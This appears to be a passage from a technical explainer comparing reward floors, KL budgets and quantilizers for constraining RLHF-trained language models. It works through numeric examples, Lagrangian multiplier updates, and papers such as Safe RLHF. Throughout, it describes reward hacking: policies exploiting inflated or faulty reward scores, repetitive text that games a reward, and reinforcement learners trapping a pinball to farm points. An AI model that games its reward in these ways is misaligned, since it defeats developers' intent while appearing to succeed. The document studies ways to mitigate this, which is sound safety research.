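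All three policies are exponential tilts of the same faulty score and differ only in the strength of the tilt. A budget of 0.036 nats would have produced the same policy as the floor, and a floor of 4.33 would have produced the same policy as the budget. The floor did better here because the developers chose it on a sound scale, before the error. If they had looked at the faulty scores, seen a maximum of 10 and asked for an average of 8, the policy would have given the fourth response 78% of the time, with a true reward of 0.20, which is worse than under the budget.

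Both forms do more damage at more ambitious settings. A floor of 2.546 and a budget of 1.655 nats matched at $\beta = 0.5$. With the false score, the floor puts 20% of the probability on the fourth response, for a true reward of 0.58, while the budget puts 74% on it, for a true reward of 0.24.

Developers can also lose the floor's protection by normalizing the scores. Khalafi and colleagues had to normalize before setting floors because their image rewards had very different scales. They used each reward's average and standard deviation over multiple batches. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar step for a medical language model. Its developers calculate these statistics from the scores of many responses, sampled from the supervised model before reinforcement learning starts, and then keep them fixed.

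Shifting or rescaling the reward doesn't affect a floor measured in the reference policy's standard deviations. But the error can affect it if the developers recompute the statistics after the error appears. The original floor was 1.14 standard deviations above the reference's average. The false score raises that average from 0.75 to 1.10 and the standard deviation from 0.89 to 2.17, so the same normalized floor now corresponds to a score of 3.57. The policy then gives the fourth response 30% of the time, and the policy's true reward is 0.53, closer to the budget's result than to the original floor's.

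### All scores too low

Now suppose each of the correct scores drops by 1, as might happen when the developers retrain the reward model. The budget and the fixed weight still give the original policy, with a divergence of 0.531 nats from the reference. But the floor of 1.763 is now as strict as a floor of 2.763 was before the drop. To reach it, the policy has to give the fourth response 80% of the time, which raises its divergence to 2.15 nats. It gives the first response only 0.3% of the time, while the reference gives it half the time.

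If the original scores were accurate, this policy earns more true reward than the developers asked for, and the damage is to qualities the reward doesn't measure. If they set the floor at the proxy point, beyond which higher scores no longer indicate better answers, the policy is now one point past it.

If every score drops by more than 1.237, even the best response scores below the floor, so no policy can satisfy the constraint. A training procedure that raises the multiplier until the constraint holds will then raise it forever, and the policy will approach one that always gives the highest-scoring response, as it would under unconstrained reward maximization. A positive KL budget can't fail this way because the reference always satisfies it. An upward shift is less dangerous for a floor. If every score rises by 1.013 or more, the reference meets the floor and training changes nothing.

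So a floor limits the harm from inflated scores, and a budget limits the harm from deflated scores and unreachable targets. Inflated scores on particular responses are probably the greater danger during training, because optimization favors those responses but doesn't push toward a uniform drop in scores. A uniform drop is also easier to catch, since developers can rescore a sample from the reference and move the floor by the difference.

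Each form also leaves one quantity unconstrained, and an unexpected value of that quantity can alert developers to a scoring error. With the false score of 10, the policy trained under the budget had an average measured reward of 4.33, although the developers believed the maximum was 3. With the lowered scores, the policy trained to meet the floor had four times the expected divergence. A developer could combine the two limits by training toward a reward floor and stopping if the divergence passes a ceiling.

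### Averages and single prompts

The constraints so far apply to an average, from which we can infer little about any one prompt. Suppose two prompts, one easy and one hard, are equally common, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The reference gets the easy prompt right 50% of the time and the hard one 5%.

| Floor | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on the average | 89% | 31% | 0.35 |
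| 0.6 on each prompt | 60% | 60% | 0.58 |

A floor on the average has a single multiplier, which raises the odds of a right answer by the same factor on both prompts, here about 8.4. This reaches the required average with the least divergence, but the hard prompt stays far below that average. Separate floors need a separate multiplier for each prompt and more divergence in total.

A floor on the average reward also lets reward errors on one prompt affect answers to another. If the reward model adds 0.5 to every answer on the easy prompt, the average floor is met with 62% right answers on the easy prompt and 8% on the hard one. A separate floor for each prompt would keep the hard prompt at 60%. Under a KL budget, the error would have no effect, because it adds the same constant to every answer on the easy prompt.

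The same problem appears when developers limit harm instead of requiring reward. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, called the cost. Its safety condition is meant to cover every response to every prompt, but that is hard to guarantee, so the method limits the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this weakness "safety compensation". In their example, any cost above zero is unsafe, and a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second response is unsafe.

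They fix this by counting negative costs as zero, so that an extremely safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. The two costs become 0 and 5, and the model fails the constraint. In one of their experiments, the starting model already satisfied the average constraint although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training on the average constraint made it no safer, while training on the corrected costs reduced the number of unsafe responses. The corrected constraint is stricter than a floor on each prompt's average because it applies to every response.

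Keeping the average still has practical advantages. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that tuning a multiplier for every prompt is tedious, and that limiting every response makes training brittle because it then depends on the single worst violation. In robotics, *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) avoids this tuning by having a neural network learn the multiplier for each state the robot encounters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two other ways to strengthen an average constraint: requiring it to hold with high statistical confidence, and constraining the whole distribution of costs.

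### Several rewards at once

With several rewards, the weighted-sum form needs a weight for each, so the developer has to decide in advance how much of one reward to give up for another, even though their units may have nothing in common. In the reward-floor form, the developer sets a minimum for each reward, and the solution is a tilt with the exponent $\lambda_1 r_1 + \dots + \lambda_m r_m$. Solving the problem determines the multipliers, which replace the weights. If the policy would meet a floor anyway, that floor's multiplier is zero.

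Rescaling one reward requires rescaling its floor, but the other floors can stay the same. With weights, rescaling one reward changes its trade-off with all the others.

A single KL budget makes the policy insensitive to the scale of the total reward, but not to the scale of one part of it. For example, in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained policies on a weighted sum of two rewards, with a KL budget of 0.01 nats on each step. The policies could choose an action that was best for the first reward, one that was best for the second, or a compromise. Equal weights led to the compromise, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 led to the action that was best for the second reward.

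Abdolmaleki and colleagues then multiplied the first reward by 20. Both policies switched to the action that was best for that reward, even though the second policy was meant to optimize mostly for the other one. Their own method gives each reward a separate KL budget, computes a tilted policy for each, and fits one policy to all of them. Its results did not change after the multiplication, because the temperature of the first reward's tilt grew by the same factor.

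In this method, a larger budget gives a reward more influence, but no budget guarantees a particular level of any reward. Abdolmaleki and colleagues accept this because, to set minimum reward levels, a developer must know beforehand what is achievable. For example, it is hard to guess how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task.

Floors can also conflict. Suppose one score rates four responses 0, 1, 2 and 3, while a second, perhaps for brevity, rates them 3, 2, 1 and 0. A policy can average 2 on either score but not on both, because each response's two scores add up to 3. Weighting the scores always produces some compromise, and the developer may not notice what was lost. Incompatible floors make the conflict visible, but only if someone monitors the multipliers.

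Many methods mix the forms. *Safe RLHF* maximizes helpfulness with a fixed KL weight while limiting the average harmfulness score. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies the more general version, which maximizes one or more rewards and sets minimum levels for the others. In such mixtures, the limits apply only to the secondary rewards. The main reward has no level at which optimization stops, so an inflated score there does the same kind of damage as under a fixed weight.

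### Ties

Many responses often earn the same reward. A math problem has many correct solutions, and a checker gives each of them a 1. Policies that are always right therefore earn equal reward, and choosing among them requires another criterion.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with five answers, of which the first three are valid. The reference assigns the valid answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Removing the invalid answers and keeping the proportions produces a policy with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which diverges from the reference by 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first answer is also always right, but it diverges by 2.30 nats, so staying closer to the reference favors the varied policy.

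*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) discusses models that are rewarded only for correct answers. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it follows the requested format, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the format. If the policy is an exact tilt of the reference, the two kinds of answer keep the odds they had under the reference, so if the reference usually follows the format, the policy tends to as well. The same applies to everything else the reward leaves out.

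Xu also shows that ties are unstable without such a rule. If the policy maximizes reward alone, an arbitrarily small change in the score of one tied response can move all the probability from one response to the other. Xu calls the KL penalty a tie-breaker that leads to the optimal policy closest to the original model, but this is strictly true only as $\beta$ approaches zero. At any larger $\beta$, the policy also gives up some reward to stay close.

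A very small $\beta$ brings back the instability, because real scores are never exactly tied. Suppose the first valid answer's score is too high by 0.02. At $\beta = 0.01$, this error multiplies the answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and raises its share of the valid answers from 20% to 65%. At $\beta = 0.45$, which corresponds to a floor of 90% when the reference is right half the time, its share rises only to about 21%. Setting the floor slightly below 100% makes the choice among valid answers much less sensitive to noise in the scores.

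Tie-breaking by closeness also fails when the model can't represent the closest policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, drawn from an alphabet of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last.

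At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimized model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on a single sequence. The same kind of model could have stayed much closer to the varied policy, but only by producing more invalid sequences. A high reward floor would force the same choice, while a lower one would allow variety.

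## How a constraint is enforced during training

With only four responses, a developer can calculate the exact tilt. A neural policy reaches it, if at all, through thousands of small updates, and the training procedure has to find the right weight on the constraint during those updates.

### Holding the divergence near a target

The simplest procedure is the fixed penalty of the weighted-sum form. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. They subtracted the penalty from the score of each sampled response:

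$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

Fixing $\beta$ doesn't fix the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target $K$ and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

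$$e = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D - K}{K},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e).$$

Suppose the target is 8 nats and the measured value is 12. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. At 8.8 nats, $\beta$ rises by 1%, and it falls when the value is below 8. Because no update raises $\beta$ by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

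Gradient descent adjusts the multiplier $\beta$ to minimize the budget Lagrangian, $R - \beta(D - K)$. The derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $-(D - K)$, so each step raises $\beta$ when the divergence $D$ exceeds the budget $K$. The adaptive penalty changes $\beta$ in the same direction, with steps that are proportional to $\beta$ and limited in size.

Limiting the size makes sense because the measured divergence is noisy. When the policy answers at once half the time and the reference does so 90% of the time, the log ratio of a single response is either −0.59 or 1.61. The true average is 0.51 nats, but an estimate from 64 responses has a standard error of 0.14.

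Adaptive control doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used it with starting values of $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and still discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats, because large divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets $\beta$ individually for each training example in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

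### Raising the reward to a floor

For a reward floor, training alternates between two updates, one to the policy and one to the multiplier. This is called a primal-dual method. The policy update lowers $D - \lambda R$, which favors closeness plus $\lambda$ times the reward. For the multiplier, start from the floor Lagrangian:

$$L_{\text{floor}} = D - \lambda\,(R - b), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{floor}}}{\partial \lambda} = b - R.$$

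The policy minimizes $L_{\text{floor}}$ and the multiplier maximizes it, so that a policy below the floor faces a growing penalty. With step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(b - R)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ must rise when the reward $R$ is below the floor $b$, but the sign of its update is easy to get wrong. Many papers maximize reward and write the Lagrangian with the opposite sign, so the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $R - b$ and the update must be gradient descent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* uses descent in its algorithms but calls the step "gradient ascent" when it describes its experiments. Taken literally, gradient ascent would lower $\lambda$ whenever the reward was too low.

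Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from turning negative. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that an earlier method omits this step. Without it, if the reference earns 0.75 and the floor is 0.5, the multiplier turns negative and training makes the policy worse until it earns exactly 0.5.

The next table follows the update in the four-response example, with a floor of 1.763 and a step size of 1.5. After each change to the multiplier, the policy moves all the way to its new optimum.

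| Multiplier updates so far | $\lambda$ | Expected reward | Floor minus reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.013 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.246 | −0.483 | 1.132 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.542 | 0.221 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.895 | −0.132 | 0.672 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.688 | 0.075 | 0.458 |

The first update moves $\lambda$ past its correct value of 1, and the policy moves more than twice as far from the reference as necessary. After that, the error in $\lambda$ roughly halves with each update.

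Near the solution, each update with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the error in $\lambda$ by $1 - \alpha \operatorname{Var}(r)$, and the variance here is 1.06. With a step size of 0.5, $\lambda$ approaches 1 from below. With a step size above 1.89, $\lambda$ no longer settles. At a step size of 2, it eventually alternates between 0.54 and 1.54, and the policies alternate between earning 1.26, which is 0.5 below the floor, and 2.26, which is 0.5 above it. Their average reward therefore equals the floor even though neither policy does. The largest stable step size also depends on the reward's units. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, which cuts that step size to a quarter.

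### Safe RLHF in practice

*Safe RLHF* used a primal-dual method to balance helpfulness against its limit on the average cost, or harmfulness score, in a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. A cost ceiling is a reward floor with the sign reversed, so the multiplier rises when the average cost is too high. The method updates the multiplier's logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C,$$

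where $J_C$ is the average cost minus its limit. This keeps $\lambda$ positive without a cutoff. To reduce noise, the method estimates the cost with a moving average, although averaging also delays the response and can add to the overshoot. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a successor for models that also take images, keeps both features.

The developers trained in three rounds. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, and $\alpha$ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% after the third round. This drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new preference data, and the last two added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

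Comparing the adaptive multiplier with fixed weights on the cost is a better test of the constraint. The developers tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more sacrificed one goal for the other, and even 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is a little surprising, because in theory a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier leads to the same policy. Perhaps the best weight was not among the seven, or perhaps changing the multiplier during training helped.

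The method also departs from the exact Lagrangian by dividing helpfulness and cost by $1 + \lambda$ while leaving the KL weight unchanged. As the multiplier $\lambda$ rises, the KL penalty therefore gets stronger relative to the weight on helpfulness.

### Why training may not settle

In the exact theory, the policy can be any distribution, but a neural network may have to jump between very different ones. Suppose the network can represent the two earlier policies, the varied one (95% valid answers at 0.5 nats) and the repetitive one (100% valid at 5 nats), but nothing in between. With a floor of 97%, the varied policy falls short, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 90, the repetitive policy becomes the better choice. It exceeds the floor, so $\lambda$ falls until training switches back to the varied policy, and the cycle repeats. The right mixture of the two would average 97%, but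 no value of $\lambda$ produces that mixture as a single policy.

Another problem is that real training doesn't re-optimize the policy after every change in the multiplier. It takes only a few gradient steps, so the policy and multiplier each keep adjusting to the other's changes. In the simplest case, one player chooses $x$ to maximize $xy$ and another chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, and the path spirals outward. If they start at a distance of 1, they are 1.64 away after 100 steps, but the average of their positions is within 0.27 of the solution.

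Many guarantees for primal-dual methods cover only the average over training, but developers deploy the last policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that they can't simply average the parameters of a large model instead.

An infeasible floor is worse, because the multiplier rises without limit. In the four-response example, with a floor of 3.1 and a step size of 1.5, every update adds at least 0.15 to $\lambda$. The logarithmic update is much more dangerous, because its steps grow with $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ starts at 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the violation stays at 1, the multiplier reaches 4.4 after 20 updates, 18 after 25 and about 200,000 after 28. The ordinary update would have reached 2.1 after 28 updates.

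Even a feasible reward floor needs a large multiplier if it is close to the highest achievable reward. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) bounds the multiplier using any policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. For a reward floor, the correct multiplier is at most that policy's extra divergence relative to the solution, divided by its margin above the floor. In the example, a floor of 2.9 requires $\lambda = 3.4$, and a floor of 2.99 requires $\lambda = 5.7$. The bound for the 2.9 floor is 4.4, using the policy that always gives the fourth response.

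### Caps, penalties and predictions

The most direct remedy is to cap the multiplier. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Moskovitz and colleagues kept theirs between −1 and 1 with a tanh function, which flattens near those limits. A negative value pushes the reward back down if it overshoots. In the 2025 paper's experiments, the tanh made the multiplier slow to react, so it stayed high for too long after the policy had met the constraint. Clipping the multiplier at −1 and 1 instead avoided this.

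A cap on the multiplier also limits the damage from an impossible floor. In the four-response example, with a cap of 1, an impossible floor of 3.1 gives the same policy as a floor of 1.763. But the cap also prevents training from reaching any achievable floor that needs a higher multiplier, such as a floor of 2.546, which needs $\lambda = 2$.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. For a reward floor, the objective becomes

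$$\text{minimize } \; D(\pi) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, b - R(\pi)\big).$$

In the exact problem, a rectified penalty with any fixed $\lambda$ above the correct multiplier gives the correct policy, because the penalty is zero once the reward reaches the floor. With a floor of 1.763 and $\lambda = 5$, the policy's reward is 1.763. Under an ordinary weighted sum with the same weight, the policy would give the fourth response 98% of the time.

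The method maximizes reward minus a weighted penalty on the average cost. This limits the violation because the best penalized policy must score at least as well as the best policy that satisfies the constraint, so its penalty can't exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a weight of $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the violation below $\varepsilon$. For example, if the maximum reward is 10 and the permitted violation is 0.1, a weight of 100 is enough. The bound applies only to the exact optimum, and the developers used a moderate weight without calculating the bound. People preferred the resulting model to the baselines in about 60% of comparisons, but the method also used a new cost model, so the penalty explains only part of the result.

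Optimistic updates address the spiral by replacing the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which predicts the next gradient by assuming that the latest change will continue. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that the last policy and multiplier then approach the exact solution at a geometric rate. This holds if the policy can be any distribution, the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin. For a neural policy, the proof only guarantees that training ends up in a neighborhood of the solution. The size of that neighborhood depends on the smallest probability the policy gives any response, which is tiny for long texts, so the bound may be uninformative for a real chatbot.

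The paper's toy problem has two actions, and the reference policy is already the best one that satisfies the constraint. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard method oscillated and failed to converge, while the optimistic method reached the solution. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the optimistic method met the safety constraint with competitive reward, and the standard method ended up less safe. However, this comparison used deliberately aggressive settings. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of *Safe RLHF*, and the multiplier's step size was 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04. The experiment is good evidence that the optimistic method works with large steps, but not that the standard method fails at ordinary settings.

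Optimism doesn't help with every oscillation either. In the four-response example, the policy re-optimizes fully each time, so there is no lag to correct, and the optimistic formula would lower the largest stable step size from 1.89 to 0.63.

### Solving for the multiplier before training

A developer can avoid the interaction between policy and multiplier by finding the multiplier before training the policy. In the exact theory, the dual depends only on the reference policy and the scores, so a developer can estimate it from a sample of scored reference responses. Huang and colleagues sample responses from the reference, score them, solve the dual, and then train the policy once with the multiplier fixed. They maximize helpfulness minus a KL penalty, subject to a minimum improvement in safety.

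The multiplier was estimated from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. The estimate became stable at about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for strict constraints. This may be because small samples can miss rare responses. In the four-response example, ten samples have a 60% chance of missing the fourth response. If they miss it and the other three appear in their usual proportions, a floor of 1.763 seems to require $\lambda = 2.2$ instead of 1. A policy trained with that multiplier would earn 2.64, far above the floor.

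Huang and colleagues then trained models for eight required safety improvements, ranging from −1.4 to 5.4 points. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones and nearly satisfied the constraints. This is encouraging because the prediction assumes an exact tilt, which a neural network may not achieve.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same idea without retraining the model. It estimates the multiplier on a small calibration set and subtracts the weighted cost from the score used to choose outputs. Raising the multiplier can only lower the expected cost, so a binary search finds the right value. The search covers a bounded interval because there may otherwise be no finite solution. The result can be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

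Wachi and colleagues split training into steps. Because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, tilting the policy for helpfulness and then for safety, or the reverse, gives the same policy as tilting for both at once. Each step can then use a simple method such as DPO. But the second step still needs the right multiplier. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, object that the theory behind the stepwise method assumes the developer already knows this multiplier. They also object that the guarantee of Huang and colleagues requires the truly optimal policy to satisfy the constraint as measured by the learned cost model, which is hard to check. Their own primal-dual version of DPO has bounds on lost reward and constraint violation that account for errors in the learned preferences.

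*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports results for a policy that only has to choose between two candidate responses to each prompt. The policy is trained to maximize safety, with a floor of −0.6473 on its average helpfulness score. The reference policy scored −0.8867, which is 0.2394 below the floor. The trained policy missed the floor by 0.0006 on the 74,000 training examples and met it on the 7,000 test examples, scoring −0.6287. The safety score also rose, from −1.90 to −1.60. The tilt is easy to compute with two candidates, so this result is close to the best case.

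### Choosing the threshold

Enforcing a KL budget requires only samples and their probabilities under both policies, not labels. Choosing the budget is harder because those probabilities don't show where quality starts to fall. Developers usually train at several settings and inspect the results, as with the 20-nat cutoff. A fixed weight has the same problem, and each candidate weight requires its own training run.

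A reward floor needs a score with a known meaning. *Safe RLHF* gets one by having annotators label each response as safe or harmful, in addition to ranking responses. The cost model learns to score safe responses below zero and harmful ones above it. The first round's limit of 0 is therefore the boundary between safe and harmful, though it applies only to the average response.

That boundary may not be reliable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero just because the other responses are safer. It also found that the cost model reacts to keywords. The model rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Such errors make the limit stricter than the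 developers intended.

A developer can also set the floor relative to the reference, as Huang and colleagues do when they require safety to improve by a chosen margin. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt then changes nothing, since the reference's average moves by the same amount, but rescaling the scores still changes how strict the floor is. The developer needs only scored samples from the reference, and can reuse them to compare several margins before training. Other methods set the floor at the proxy point or, like the robotics method ConsMimic, estimate the floor during a warm-up phase.

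The developer can also use the same samples to help detect a floor that can't be met. If the highest-scoring response to each prompt averages 2.5 across prompts, no reweighting of those samples can meet a floor of 3. A larger sample might contain better responses, but meeting the floor would then depend on outputs that the reference rarely produces.

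## Floors on every output: conditioning, quantilizers and best-of-n

A developer who wants to rule out bad responses altogether can set a reward floor $c$ for each of the policy's responses instead of for their average.

### Conditioning the reference

Let $A$ be the set of responses that score at least $c$, and $P(A)$ the probability that the reference policy gives one of them. The closest policy that stays inside $A$ is the reference conditioned on $A$:

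$$\pi_A(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{P(A)} \;\text{ for } y \in A, \qquad \pi_A(y) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

To prove this, take any policy $\pi$ that puts all its probability on $A$, and replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the KL divergence with $P(A)\,\pi_A(y)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y \in A} \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{P(A)\,\pi_A(y)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_A) - \log P(A).$$

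The last term is the same for every such policy, and the divergence from $\pi_A$ is zero only when $\pi = \pi_A$. So the conditioned reference $\pi_A$ is the unique solution, and its divergence from the reference is $-\log P(A)$.

In the four-response example (probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, rewards 0 to 3), only the last two responses meet the floor of $c = 2$. Their probabilities sum to 0.2, so the policy gives them 75% and 25% of the time. Its average reward is 2.25, and its divergence is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61 nats.

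An exponential tilt with $\beta = 0.66$ reaches the same average with a KL divergence from the reference of only 1.14 nats. But it still gives responses below the floor 19% of the time. It also raises the probability of the fourth response to 49%, nearly ten times that under the reference, while conditioning makes it five times as likely. This difference matters if the fourth response scores well for a bad reason.

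Suppose, as before, that the reward model gives the fourth response a 10 when its true value is 0. The size of the error doesn't affect conditioning, because the response had already passed. The policy stays the same, and its true reward is 1.5, against 0.60 for the reference. With a floor of 2.25 on the average, the policy reaches the floor mostly through the inflated score, and its true reward is 0.59.

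The weakness of conditioning is that a small change in score near the threshold can change the policy a lot. If the third response's score falls from 2 to 1.99, only the fourth response passes, and the policy gives it every time. The same drop would hardly change a tilted policy.

Conditioning needs no training, because a developer can sample from the reference until a response passes. This takes $1/P(A)$ draws on average, or five here. That average is the exponential of the divergence, so a floor with a divergence of 10 nats takes about 22,000 draws per answer. The sampling never ends if nothing passes.

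### Quantilizers

A fixed score $c$ is only as meaningful as the reward model's scale. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed fixing a fraction instead. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by estimated utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

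With $q = 0.2$, the quantilizer in the example is the same policy as the floor of 2. With $q = 0.1$, the cutoff falls within the third response's share, and the quantilizer returns the third and fourth responses half the time each. The quantilizer depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so stretching or shifting the scores has no effect.

The main result is a bound on harm that the utility estimate misses. Let $h(y) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of a response. The quantilizer $Q$ never makes a response more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so

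$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_y Q(y)\,h(y) \le \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q}\,h(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h].$$

For any cost function, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% has at most 10 times the reference distribution's expected cost, and one that uses the top 1% has at most 100 times. If the fourth response has a hidden cost of 100, the expected cost is 5 under the reference and 25 under the quantilizer with $q = 0.2$, which is the limit of five times. The tilt with the same average reward has an expected cost of 49.

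The quantilizer also solves a budget problem, one where the budget caps each probability ratio instead of an average. Suppose a developer maximizes expected reward but doesn't let the policy make any response more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference does. The best policy gives the highest-scoring response as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities sum to one. This is the quantilizer, at least when the cutoff falls between two responses, so the floor and the budget share their solutions here too.

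Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's optimality theorem. True performance is the measured reward plus a hidden term. The designer knows only that the hidden term is never positive and that it averages at least $-k$ under the demonstrations. A quantilizer then guarantees an expected performance of at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \frac{k}{q},$$

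and no other policy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer. To see why, imagine an adversary who assigns the hidden cost. Against any policy, the adversary does most damage by loading the whole cost onto the response whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. For a given largest factor, the quantilizer earns the most reward.

In the example, the tilt with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the fourth response's probability by 5.86 and has an expected reward of 1.76, compared with 2.29 for a quantilizer with the same largest factor. But the tilt is much closer to the reference in KL divergence, at 0.53 nats against the quantilizer's 1.61. Which policy is better depends on whether the developer is more worried about a concentrated hidden harm or a broad loss of the reference's behavior.

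Carey also warns that picking the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation can incur unbounded loss when actions are continuous. An exact tilt with bounded rewards avoids this because it spreads probability across actions and multiplies each action's probability under imitation by at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward.

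### Choosing the fraction, and when not to quantilize

The guarantee also determines the best $q$ if the designer knows $k$. In the four-response example:

| Expected hidden cost of the reference, $k$ | Best $q$ | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 0.05 | always the fourth response |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.2 | third and fourth responses |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | all but the first response |
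| above 0.75 | 1 | the reference unchanged |

But $k$ is the average of a cost nobody has measured. As a rougher rule, the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* suggests quantilizing if some fairly common actions do much better than the average demonstration, and imitating otherwise.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumption that the hidden term is never positive. If the reward model can miss benefits of any size as well as harms, Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy does something less often than the reference does, and that thing may be very valuable. For example, the quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ drops responses that make up 80% of what the reference does. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization, never from a policy in between.

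Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty rewards. In each game, the quantilizer learned by behavior cloning from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, a method similar to return-conditioned imitation. The proxy reward was rightward position for a car stuck between two hills, forward lean for a one-legged hopping robot, and the in-game score for a pinball table on which players can trap the ball between bumpers to collect points forever.

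Reinforcement learning on the proxy exploited the fault in all three games, and quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The theorem assumes that the quantilizer knows the base distribution, but these quantilizers learned from samples. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games left only about four to learn from.

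### Bad references and repeated decisions

The bound is relative to the reference, so it is weaker when the reference is riskier. If the reference causes a disaster once in a million responses, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may cause one every 10,000 responses. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *explained simply quantilizers* worries about using a language model as the reference, because it learns what people do partly from fiction.

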